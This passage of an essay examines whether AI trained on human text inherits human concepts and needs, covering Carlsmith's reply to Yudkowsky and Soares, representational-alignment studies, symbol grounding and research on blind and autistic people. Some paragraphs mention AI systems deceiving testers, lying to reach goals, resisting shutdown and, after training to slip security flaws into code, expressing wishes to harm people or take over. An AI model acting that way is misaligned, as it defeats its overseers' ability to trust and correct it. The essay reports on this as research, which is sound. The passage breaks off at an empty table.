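Inherited concepts may match human ones only roughly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how much this matters in a 2025 essay on how human-like a safe AI's motives need to be. He calls motives human-like if they are structured by human concepts. A machine whose only goal was paperclips would qualify, as long as its concept of a paperclip matched the human one.

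Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but would lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system. They often compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who like sex and sweet food and use condoms. Carlsmith replies that natural selection could not have aimed people directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early on, so these concepts are available when developers begin to shape their behaviour.

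He also thinks people should learn from AI systems' good behaviour as well as their bad behaviour. Anyone who took the disturbing conduct of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard should take the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it is easier.

Carlsmith's main argument assumes that an AI's concepts really are strange. Image classifiers evidently don't recognise cats as people do, because small changes that would fool no person can make them answer wrongly. Yet they are right about most new pictures, including many unlike those in their training, and are reliable enough to be useful. Carlsmith then imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI might still be honest whenever it matters. Two people can also disagree about whether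 some far-fetched case would be a lie, and that alone is no reason to trust either of them less.

How exact a concept has to be depends on its use. Recognising a cat requires a less exact concept than creating the most cat-like image possible, because a search for the extreme tends to find the places where the concept is wrong. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine would need exactly the right values if it pursued a long-term goal as hard as it could, and he thinks current methods can't provide them. He would rather build AI systems that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Honesty would work as a filter in such a system. An honest person rules out lying and then decides on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing she could do.

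This is encouraging for needs, because many of them can be met. An assistant that checks whether the widower is eating enough can be slightly wrong about how much is enough without doing harm. But if its makers told it to make his life as good as possible, it would pursue any mistaken idea of a good life as far as it could.

But Carlsmith is writing about safety, and an assistant can be safe without being much help. One that only followed instructions would turn the widower's daughter away because he asked it to, even though he may need the opposite. He or its makers could tell it to speak up when an order seems likely to hurt him, but it would have to recognise such orders, and a slightly wrong concept of harm could make it miss important ones.

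Carlsmith concedes that the motives of current systems would quite plausibly look very strange if people understood them, and that this strangeness makes a system's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. A machine pursuing a long-term goal may find a way round any list of forbidden actions, or may lie to achieve the goal. Unlike a cat classifier, it may also behave well in tests to mislead the testers. Carlsmith says that relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives "seems extremely dangerous". He hopes that less powerful systems, which people can still test and restrict, will help researchers find a better method before anyone has to rely on such drives.

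### Imitating a trait and having it

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a machine acquires human qualities by learning to predict human words. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of their book's online supplement, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar. She could become very good at this without getting drunk, and drinking would make her worse at it, since she might confuse Alice with Carol. They think a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would speak kindly, perhaps movingly enough to make them cry, but that it "wouldn't be real."

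Yudkowsky and Soares draw part of their case from the simulation view. They expect a language model to predict people differently from how people predict each other. People can use their own anger to predict an angry friend's, but the model starts out unlike any of the people it has to predict.

The argument is a reason not to take a model's kind words as evidence that it is kind. It doesn't count against the claim that a machine can understand people, since the actress understands the drunks extremely well without being one herself.

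Marks and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor or an author, and they agree that the assistant is only a character. They are unsure whether the model has purposes of its own. On one view, an alien mind plays the character for its own purposes. On another, the model is more like a computer's operating system, and only the characters it runs have purposes.

Their evidence is mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it continued them as part of a data file, which gives no hint of a mind with plans of its own. In another test, the text described a coin toss that would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an easy problem about dice or a request to help poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's words, not the assistant's, yet it gave the dice problem an 88% chance and the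 poisoning 1%. In a series of such tests, the version without assistant training usually put the odds near even, so the assistant's preferences had affected what the trained model wrote as the user.

Training can also spread a trait well beyond the situation in which the model learned it. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code, it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the training prompts openly asked for the flaws. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from human writing what sort of person secretly sabotages someone's code, and had become more like that person. The spread of the trait shows that the model did more than memorise responses, though it doesn't show that the model feels any malice.

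### Knowing and caring

Even a complete understanding of the widower's needs would not make an assistant meet them. Some people argue that a machine too stupid to understand what we mean would be too stupid to be dangerous, while a clever one would understand and so be safe. Alignment researchers answer that "the genie knows but doesn't care". A genie that could grant any wish would know what the wisher meant, but would act on it only if its own aims gave it a reason to.

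The original argument also depended on programmers having to specify a machine's goals while it was still too simple to understand people. Later it would understand what they had meant, but it would still have the goals they had given it. With language models, much of the understanding comes first, so developers can use the word "need" in an instruction that the model can already interpret. They still have to make the model act on that concept.

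In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether such training makes a machine more likely to care about the things people write about, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the problem to monkeys at typewriters. Asking the monkeys for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, and correcting their typing errors, improves the odds astronomically, but the odds remain hopeless. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. Carlsmith replies that the target is narrow only for a machine that will optimise the whole future by its own values. He has seen no comparable argument that slightly wrong concepts would lead to disaster in a machine that follows instructions. This seems right as a criticism of the monkey comparison, which assumes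 a target that small, but it doesn't show that developers will hit the larger one.

A system that only imitated people might be even safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that such a system could drive humanity extinct, including two of Yudkowsky's. However, few developers now train systems by imitation alone.

### What the view shares with its rivals

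Defenders of the inheritance view agree with the simulation theorists that knowledge of human needs came from people who had been hungry, lost someone and been brought up by parents. If people had never had bodies or childhoods, their books would be no use for understanding the widower. Defenders also accept that a machine that learned only from its own trials might miss much of what matters to people, as the boat-racing program failed to learn what a race is.

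People who hold this view agree with those who favour machine-native knowledge that a learner can come to understand human needs by a very unhuman route. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even ten trillion would be 50,000 times as much, far more language than a child could take in while learning what a closed door means.

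### The shift away from human text

The view depends on human writing remaining the main source of what models learn. Silver and Sutton want machines to learn mostly from their own experience instead, and developers have moved some way in that direction. Developers still train models on text first, but they use a growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program or another model scores.

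The change has been fast. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that this stage probably took less than 10% as much computing as the original training on text for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It adds that the computing used for such training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on this training as generally small. Seven months later, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) credited the training with major gains in ability and reported that the laboratories were intent on scaling it up.

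In February, a manager at Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, similarly said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before, according to Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026). That is one supplier's workload, so it can't be read as a share of all training. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, identified only one developer, Cursor, that had plainly said it used more computing after the training on text than during it. Cursor said this about its coding model Composer 1.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the public data on the growth of reinforcement learning thin.

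The training stage that uses the most computing may not teach a model the most. A model trained on text can correct its predictions at every word, while a long attempt at a task may earn only a single score at the end. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning yields far less information than training on text for the same amount of computing. Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model has already learned from people. The Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a model can't learn from its successes unless it sometimes succeeds, so developers pay large numbers of human experts to write examples for each skill.

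The choice of training tasks also matters. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says that laboratories are betting on millions of tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether the code runs or the right item was ordered. No program can check whether someone was right to leave a widower alone, so this kind of training will add little to what a model knows about grief. But it could change for the worse how the model uses that knowledge, because it rewards whatever gets the task done.

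Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of this kind could give models aims that don't come from any human-like character, particularly in settings unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings. They think this had not happened by the end of 2025, even though developers greatly expanded such training that year, but they base this on intuition rather than measurement.

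The training text is also changing, because developers have models write some of it, though the amount is hard to establish. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. The rest included producing synthetic data, but the estimate doesn't separate that from experiments and basic research. Marks and colleagues note that writing about earlier chatbots is also entering the training text and already seems to influence how new assistants behave. If a future model learns about widowers partly from pages that an earlier model wrote, it will get some of the human background at second hand, along with any mistakes the earlier model made.

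## Do minds trained differently arrive at the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world itself makes some concepts useful. If so, minds that learn from different data in different ways should end up with many of the same concepts. Researchers have tested this by comparing neural networks with one another and with people. Their results depend heavily on how they measure agreement, and much of the dispute is now about the measures.

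### How to compare concepts

Two systems' representations can't be compared number by number. One network may represent a dog by a list of 768 numbers and another by a list of 4,096, and the tenth number in one list has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Nobody can read such a list out of a person. Researchers therefore present the same items to both systems and compare how similar each pair of items is for each system. People can rate the pairs, while for a network, researchers calculate how close together its lists of numbers are. Representational alignment is the degree to which the two sets of similarity scores match.

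A straightforward way to measure the match is to correlate the two sets of distances, which researchers call representational similarity analysis. Another way is to take each item in turn, find its *k* nearest neighbours in each system, and count how many of them the two systems share:

score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both systems.

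These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the widower and his assistant each rate, from 0 to 10, how different four callers are from one another.

| Pair of callers | Widower | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter and sister | 8 | 1 |
| Nurse and postman | 1 | 8 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 9 | 9 |

The widower sees the nurse and the postman as much the same, because both come as part of their job, but he sees his daughter and his sister as nothing alike. The assistant treats the two relatives as nearly interchangeable and sharply separates the nurse, who needs to come in, from the postman, who doesn't. Yet in both columns the daughter and the sister are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the nurse and the postman, so the neighbour score with *k* = 1 is a perfect 1. The correlation between the two sets of six distances is only about 0.05, but it rises to 0.92 if we replace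 the distances with their ranks, because the same two pairs have the smallest distances in both columns.

This assistant would know who belongs to the family, but if the daughter couldn't come on Sunday, it might invite the sister instead and consider the problem solved.

### One picture of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks that learn from either should get closer to the same model of it as they improve.

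Their main reason is that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so a network trained on more tasks has fewer ways to represent things. They add that larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove that convergence happens in a simplified world. In this world, each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A learner sees pairs of pictures, or pairs of sentences, and learns to tell those that occurred close together from those that someone paired at random. Apart from a constant, the best such learner will give two observations this similarity:

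similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a* and *b* together) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

The fraction is how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If rain and umbrellas go together in the world, they go together equally often in the pictures and in the sentences, so both learners end up with the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues found something like this with colours. They compared a representation based on which colours occur together in pictures with one based on text. Both arranged the colours in roughly the same way, and both were close to how people perceive them.

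Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when pictures and sentences carry different information. They doubt that words can fully describe watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

For evidence from real networks, Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. The researchers then gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement was real, but Huh and colleagues left open whether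 the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a genuine difference.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues explain it, isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge on it. This philosophical objection doesn't affect the measurements, but it does affect what anyone can conclude from them. Two networks may agree because both have the world right, but they may also agree without having it right.

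### The dispute over size and scale

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that networks can look more alike merely because they are larger. Some similarity measures give even unrelated networks a positive score when the networks use many numbers for each item and researchers test them on few items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances to match by luck. More capable networks are usually larger, so researchers can mistake both effects for convergence.

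To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted agreement only if it exceeded nearly all the agreement that shuffling produced. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' complete tables of similarities and so reflects their overall geometry. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are near each other but not about how near they are. The networks resemble the widower and his assistant in this respect.

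Two months later, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned the agreement on neighbours too. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two networks may share that neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model can match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one that names the same make. For one pair of a vision model and a language model, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. Agreement between vision and language models was stable only if the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, so that the test always covered the nearest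 1%.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail can't fully explain the difference. These differences within categories matter because needs often depend on fine distinctions. For example, a man who wants to be left alone and a man who no longer expects anyone to come may both not answer the door, but they have different needs.

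In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the earlier comparison had changed two things at once, because it set which items are close neighbours against how far apart all the items are. They therefore also measured which items are related across the whole collection, by joining all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counting the links that two networks had in common. Agreement on these links also rose with ability, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When the links also had to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. On this account, networks agree about both near and far relations, but much less about distances.

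In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that the correction may have removed the agreement on overall geometry. With CKA, the chance score, meaning the score for shuffled data, differs from layer to layer and is highest in layers whose numbers vary in many independent ways. A search for the best match in shuffled data therefore tends to find those layers. The correction then subtracts their high chance score, even if the true best match was in other layers. If this chance score grows faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can turn a rising trend into a falling one. The table shows how closely CKA with vision models followed model size in four families of language models, where 1 means that it always rose with size and −1 that it always fell.

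| Family of language models | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The trend held in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the chance score. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that the question of convergence on overall geometry is still open.

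They also question the other two critiques. Enlarging the collection brings each item's neighbours closer, so at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from testing at a finer scale. In the kind of test that You and colleagues used, about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test adds little to a count of neighbours.

Shi and colleagues' results don't establish convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. In BLOOMZ, scaling the numbers differently before the comparison reversed the trend at the middle layer for both CKA and shared neighbours. They also stretched one network's distances to fit the other's, and flexible stretching helped hardly more than a straight-line fit. Vision and language models therefore put many distances in a different order, rather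 than just measuring them on different scales.

Broad categories survive all these tests. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests a possible explanation, which is that networks learn the same attributes but weight them differently. Things that share many attributes would then end up close together in every good network, though the exact distances would vary. A daughter and a sister would be close because both are relatives, women and old acquaintances, however much weight each attribute gets. The paper also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones, presumably because they see more examples of common words. If so, agreement is likely to be weakest on things people seldom write about, such as what a man feels for his newspaper seller.

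### Agreement that ends at the decision

Networks that represent a situation similarly may still respond to it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier, using only the model's internal numbers, could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and it fell sharply for nearly every pair.

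The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If convergence came from representing reality accurately, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right. This was true in mathematics, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. For common sense, which is closer to understanding people, the difference was negligible.

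Untrained networks with random weights scored higher on CKA, a measure of how similar networks' internal representations are, than trained ones did (0.864 against 0.612). Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common design, and that training makes them less alike. They didn't make the correction for size that Gröger and colleagues recommend, so the absolute scores may be too high, but the untrained networks were also more alike when measured by a count of shared neighbours.

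The drop after the decision is harder to interpret. A model's last layers prepare its next piece of text, and these models divide text into different pieces, so some of the drop may reflect wording rather than judgement. Still, two assistants could represent the widower's order in nearly the same way, and so have a high alignment score, yet disagree about whether to open the door to his daughter.

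Alignment also doesn't settle what a representation is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern in the brain occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Something has to make the pattern a mistaken representation of a dog in the second case, rather than a correct representation of "a dog or a badly lit horse". Correlation can't decide this, because the pattern correlates with both dogs and badly lit horses. Two classifiers that had both learned to call snow "wolf" would agree perfectly and both have the wrong concept. Landau and Keren recommend finding out how the rest of the system uses the pattern, and what counts as success or failure when it does.

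### Where networks match people

The same methods can compare networks with people, and researchers can go beyond a single score by examining which features, or dimensions, of things explain the judgements. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) did this for pictures of objects. People's judgements of similarity depended more on what the objects were than on how they looked, while networks relied mainly on looks. For instance, a person might group a birthday cake with candles, and such a network might group it with a white drum. Many of the networks' dimensions only approximated the human ones they at first seemed to match. A network can therefore sort pictures much as people do but base this on different features.

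Language models learn from sentences, which record more of what things mean to people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the concepts that models trained only to predict text inferred from context. Their representations predicted people's judgements well and closely matched patterns of human brain activity. Because these models had never seen or handled anything, much of the structure of human concepts can evidently be learned from language alone.

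The match is uneven, though. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 represented 4,442 words in five areas: emotion, salience, mental imagery, the senses and movement. Both models matched people closely in areas that don't depend on the senses or movement, and less closely in those that do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the study linked its gains to training on pictures, which also seemed to help with touch. Both models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

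The close match outside the senses and movement is encouraging for understanding human needs. But it is much easier to know how strongly people associate the word "funeral" with sadness than to know whether a particular man, three weeks after a funeral, is sad in a way that company would help. The language models' training data may also have included published ratings of the same words, in which case part of the match would come from memorization.

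People and machines may also differ in what they leave out. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how the two trade brevity against meaning when they form concepts. In its example, someone hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids", dropping the breed and colour but keeping the danger to children. The paper cautions that its measures are only a stand-in for human abstraction. Still, the example suggests why such differences could matter, since what people keep reflects what they care about. A machine's equally brief summary of a month of the widower's life might keep the number of calls he ignored but omit that he always answered his sister.

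### Chess concepts that people did not have

All the networks compared so far learned from pictures or text that people had supplied. AlphaZero taught itself chess, so its knowledge depends much less on human examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations and looked for ones that went beyond what human players already knew. They taught some of these to four of the world's top grandmasters, using chess positions that illustrated each concept. All four got better at solving such positions.

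The experiment counts against the idea that all good learners end up with the same concepts. AlphaZero and human masters played the same game with the same aim, and people had studied it for centuries. If these favourable conditions had led to complete convergence, people would have had no new concepts to learn from AlphaZero.

It also supports co-author Kim's view that ideas can pass between machines and people. The grandmasters learned from examples, without anything like AlphaZero's training.

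Such teaching may not work as well in other subjects. Only four players took part, practice may account for some of their gain, and top grandmasters are unusually good at learning chess ideas. They could also check a new idea by working out what would follow on the board. And they were learning from a machine, whereas an assistant in the widower's home would have to learn from a man who may not be able to say what he means by an intrusive visit, let alone find clear examples of one.

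### Human data and everyday objects

Sotala's objection to word embeddings, that people had supplied the data, also applies to all these comparisons except AlphaZero. Even for vision models, people chose what to photograph and which pictures to put online, and other people wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make systems that think as people do, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

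Agreement between such networks therefore fits the natural abstraction hypothesis and the inheritance view equally well. The networks may share the concept of a dog because dogs form a natural group, or because people group dogs together in the millions of pictures and sentences they have produced. A better test would compare a language model with a network trained on data that people hadn't selected or described, such as years of footage from unattended cameras or the experience of a robot that set its own tasks. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that do many things well. They say that a system built for a single purpose might take shortcuts that have little to do with reality, as the boat-racing program did.

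Most of the tests also use objects. The dispute over convergence rests largely on photographs and captions, which seldom show what makes a visit an intrusion or an act a betrayal. A photograph of a closed front door looks the same whether the man behind it wants peace or is ashamed to let anyone see him cry. Vision and language models already differ on fine distinctions between cars, so their agreement on broad categories is weak evidence about fine distinctions between people's situations. Language models were trained on text about such situations, so comparing them with people is a better test.

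Researchers could use existing methods to compare the concepts of people and models. For example, they could describe three visits to a widower, from a daughter who comes unannounced, a neighbour with a casserole and a nurse with a key, and ask people and models which is the odd one out. Over many such sets, the answers would show whether the models group visits by who comes, what the visitor brings or how much the visitor asks of him. People wouldn't all agree, and the widower might group the visits differently from his daughter. Researchers would therefore need to know how well people agree with one another before they could learn much from a model's score.

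## Can one understand what one has never felt?

Language models match people's concepts least well when those concepts depend on the senses or movement. Many needs also depend on the body. The widower's back aches, he sleeps three hours a night, and nobody has touched him since the funeral. His assistant has never felt pain, tiredness or a hand on its shoulder. If a mind can't understand what it has never experienced, the assistant can't learn to understand these needs by reading about them. Some people also lack particular experiences, so researchers can test this idea on people as well as on machines.

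### Words that lead only to other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a computer could mean anything, apart from the meaning that people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his illustration. Someone who knows no language at all tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. She looks up a word and finds a row of unfamiliar characters, looks those up and finds more, and never gets from the characters to the things they stand for.

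Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. A learner must first be able to tell things apart and recognise them through its senses, and attach a basic set of words to them. It can then learn other words from descriptions that combine these. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. His argument therefore doesn't require experience of everything one talks about, but it does require enough to learn the basic words, which a model trained purely on text lacks.

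Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. They imagined two people, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well, and when she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can tell her it's a great idea. But when a bear attacks her and she asks what she can do with some sticks, the octopus can't work out anything useful to say, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, by which they meant the relation between words and what speakers use them to convey.

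Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* describes the long dispute, and some outright confusion, over this claim. What the octopus can do is a separate question from what its words mean. Bender and Koller gave their bear message to GPT-2, an early language model, and got useless answers, but current models answer such requests sensibly. The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas the models have read advice from many people who have met bears. The example was therefore a poor guide to what a text-trained system could do, but such a system might still give good advice without meaning anything by it.

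Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to the argument about meaning. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, among them links to sensation and movement, links between words, and the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. They take Harnad's problem to be about referential grounding, which means that a system's internal states are about things in the world. They argue that a text-only model can have this if people's feedback has shaped it, because that gives it the right kind of causal history with the world. They add that pictures and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient. A program could learn which captions go with which pictures and still lack it. But they don't claim that a model with referential grounding understands anything.

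In *Language writ large*, which he wrote as a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad still says that language models completely lack grounding in sensation and movement. He suggests that they may do so well without it because of constraints within human language that become apparent only at a very large scale. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick argues that informed people still disagree about how much grounding matters even to human meaning. She would therefore look for measurable differences between learners with and without it, especially for concepts where experience should matter most.

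### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind can't ground the word "red" in sight. Yet according to the review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, they acquire concepts that strongly resemble those of sighted people, including concepts of things that others usually learn about by looking. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that nobody could think without mental images, and many sighted people assume that their own concepts depend on them.

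Colour is the hardest case, since nobody can touch, smell or taste it. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, says that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues found that blind and sighted adults both expect two bananas to have the same colour, and two stop signs, but not two cars. Both groups can explain that a banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, and a car can be any colour its buyer likes. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to name yellow as the colour of bananas, so the two groups agreed more on the explanations than on the colours of particular things.

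Sighted people tend to think that red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who lost their sight early in life think so too, though less strongly. They must have learned this association at least partly without seeing colours.

In another study, Judy Kim, Bedny and a colleague asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to put animals in order of size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour, though they differed on some sizes. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports, for example, that everyone judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

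In a study by Kim and her colleagues, the pattern of errors suggested that blind participants were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. They might reason, for instance, that a bat has skin like a mammal's but a shape like a bird's. If they had simply remembered what sighted people told them, such as that elephants are grey, they should have done best on the features that are easiest to describe. But sighted people could describe colour most easily, and colour was where the blind and sighted groups disagreed most.

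This is encouraging for a machine that learns from text, because people evidently get more from language than a list of descriptions. It also suggests that such a machine might go wrong when a feature is arbitrary or goes unmentioned, since inference works well when the feature follows from something else the learner knows. An assistant could infer that a bereaved man may sleep badly, but it would have more trouble inferring that this particular man can't sleep on the left side of the bed.

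People can also have knowledge without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes another experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Sighted people see a lemon and a banana as similar partly because of their colour.

The comparison between blind people and machines is limited because someone born blind lacks only sight, while a text-trained model has no senses at all. The blind person can often touch or hear what she can't see, and she has a human brain and a lifetime among people. The experiments refute the general claim that one can't understand what one has never sensed, but they don't show how many senses a learner can do without.

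### People whose experience differs

If people need shared experience to understand each other, then two people whose experiences differ should each misread the other. Psychologists had usually attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton proposed that the misunderstanding goes both ways, and called it a "double empathy problem". *The social self*, a review of how people combine signals in conversation, quotes his definition of the problem as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)". He thought such a breakdown was more likely the more the two people's dispositions differed.

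Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea by having people pass a story down a chain. A researcher told the story to the first person, who told it to the second, and so on. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and some alternated between the two. In the first study, with 72 people, the autistic chains passed on the story as accurately as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details faster. People also reported better rapport with partners from their own group. The result became influential, but it was based on only three chains of each type.

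In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people in chains of six at three universities in Britain and the United States. They registered their predictions in advance and used both a made-up story and a factual passage. Autistic chains again did about as well as non-autistic ones overall, though they lost details of the made-up story slightly faster. This time the mixed chains did no worse. The results were more likely if the type of chain made no difference than if it did, by a factor of about eight for the made-up story and 125 for the factual passage.

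Rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains and improved when people knew whether their partners were autistic. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the new participants varied more in age, sex, ethnicity and other respects, which may have hidden the effect of matching on autism alone. Some autistic participants may also have worked hard to fit in. But the larger study is the better evidence, and it counts against the idea that this kind of difference in experience is enough to disrupt the transfer of information.

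It is weaker evidence about needs, because a person can repeat a story accurately without knowing how the teller feels. Here Crompton and colleagues cite studies that support Milton. Non-autistic people have trouble recognising autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and overestimate how self-centred autistic people are. They have even reported being helpful to autistic people when researchers found no sign of helpful behaviour. That last finding should worry anyone who designs an assistant, because it could take in the widower's words accurately and still misjudge his state and count the visit a success.

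### What language models miss about bodies

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made the kind of comparison that Pavlick recommends. They extended the 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people to two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, using the same 4,442 words. Seven of the rating scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct connection to the senses or movement. Six measured how far people experience what a word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Five measured how far they experience it by moving the legs, arms, mouth, head or torso.

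The models at first refused to rate words on the bodily scales because they had no body, so Xu and colleagues changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much human beings do. This is the right question for understanding needs, because the assistant has to know how the widower experiences a night without sleep, not how it would experience one itself.

They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other.

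| Type of scale | Cases where a model matched people's agreement with each other | Cases tested (4 models on each scale) |
|---|---|---|
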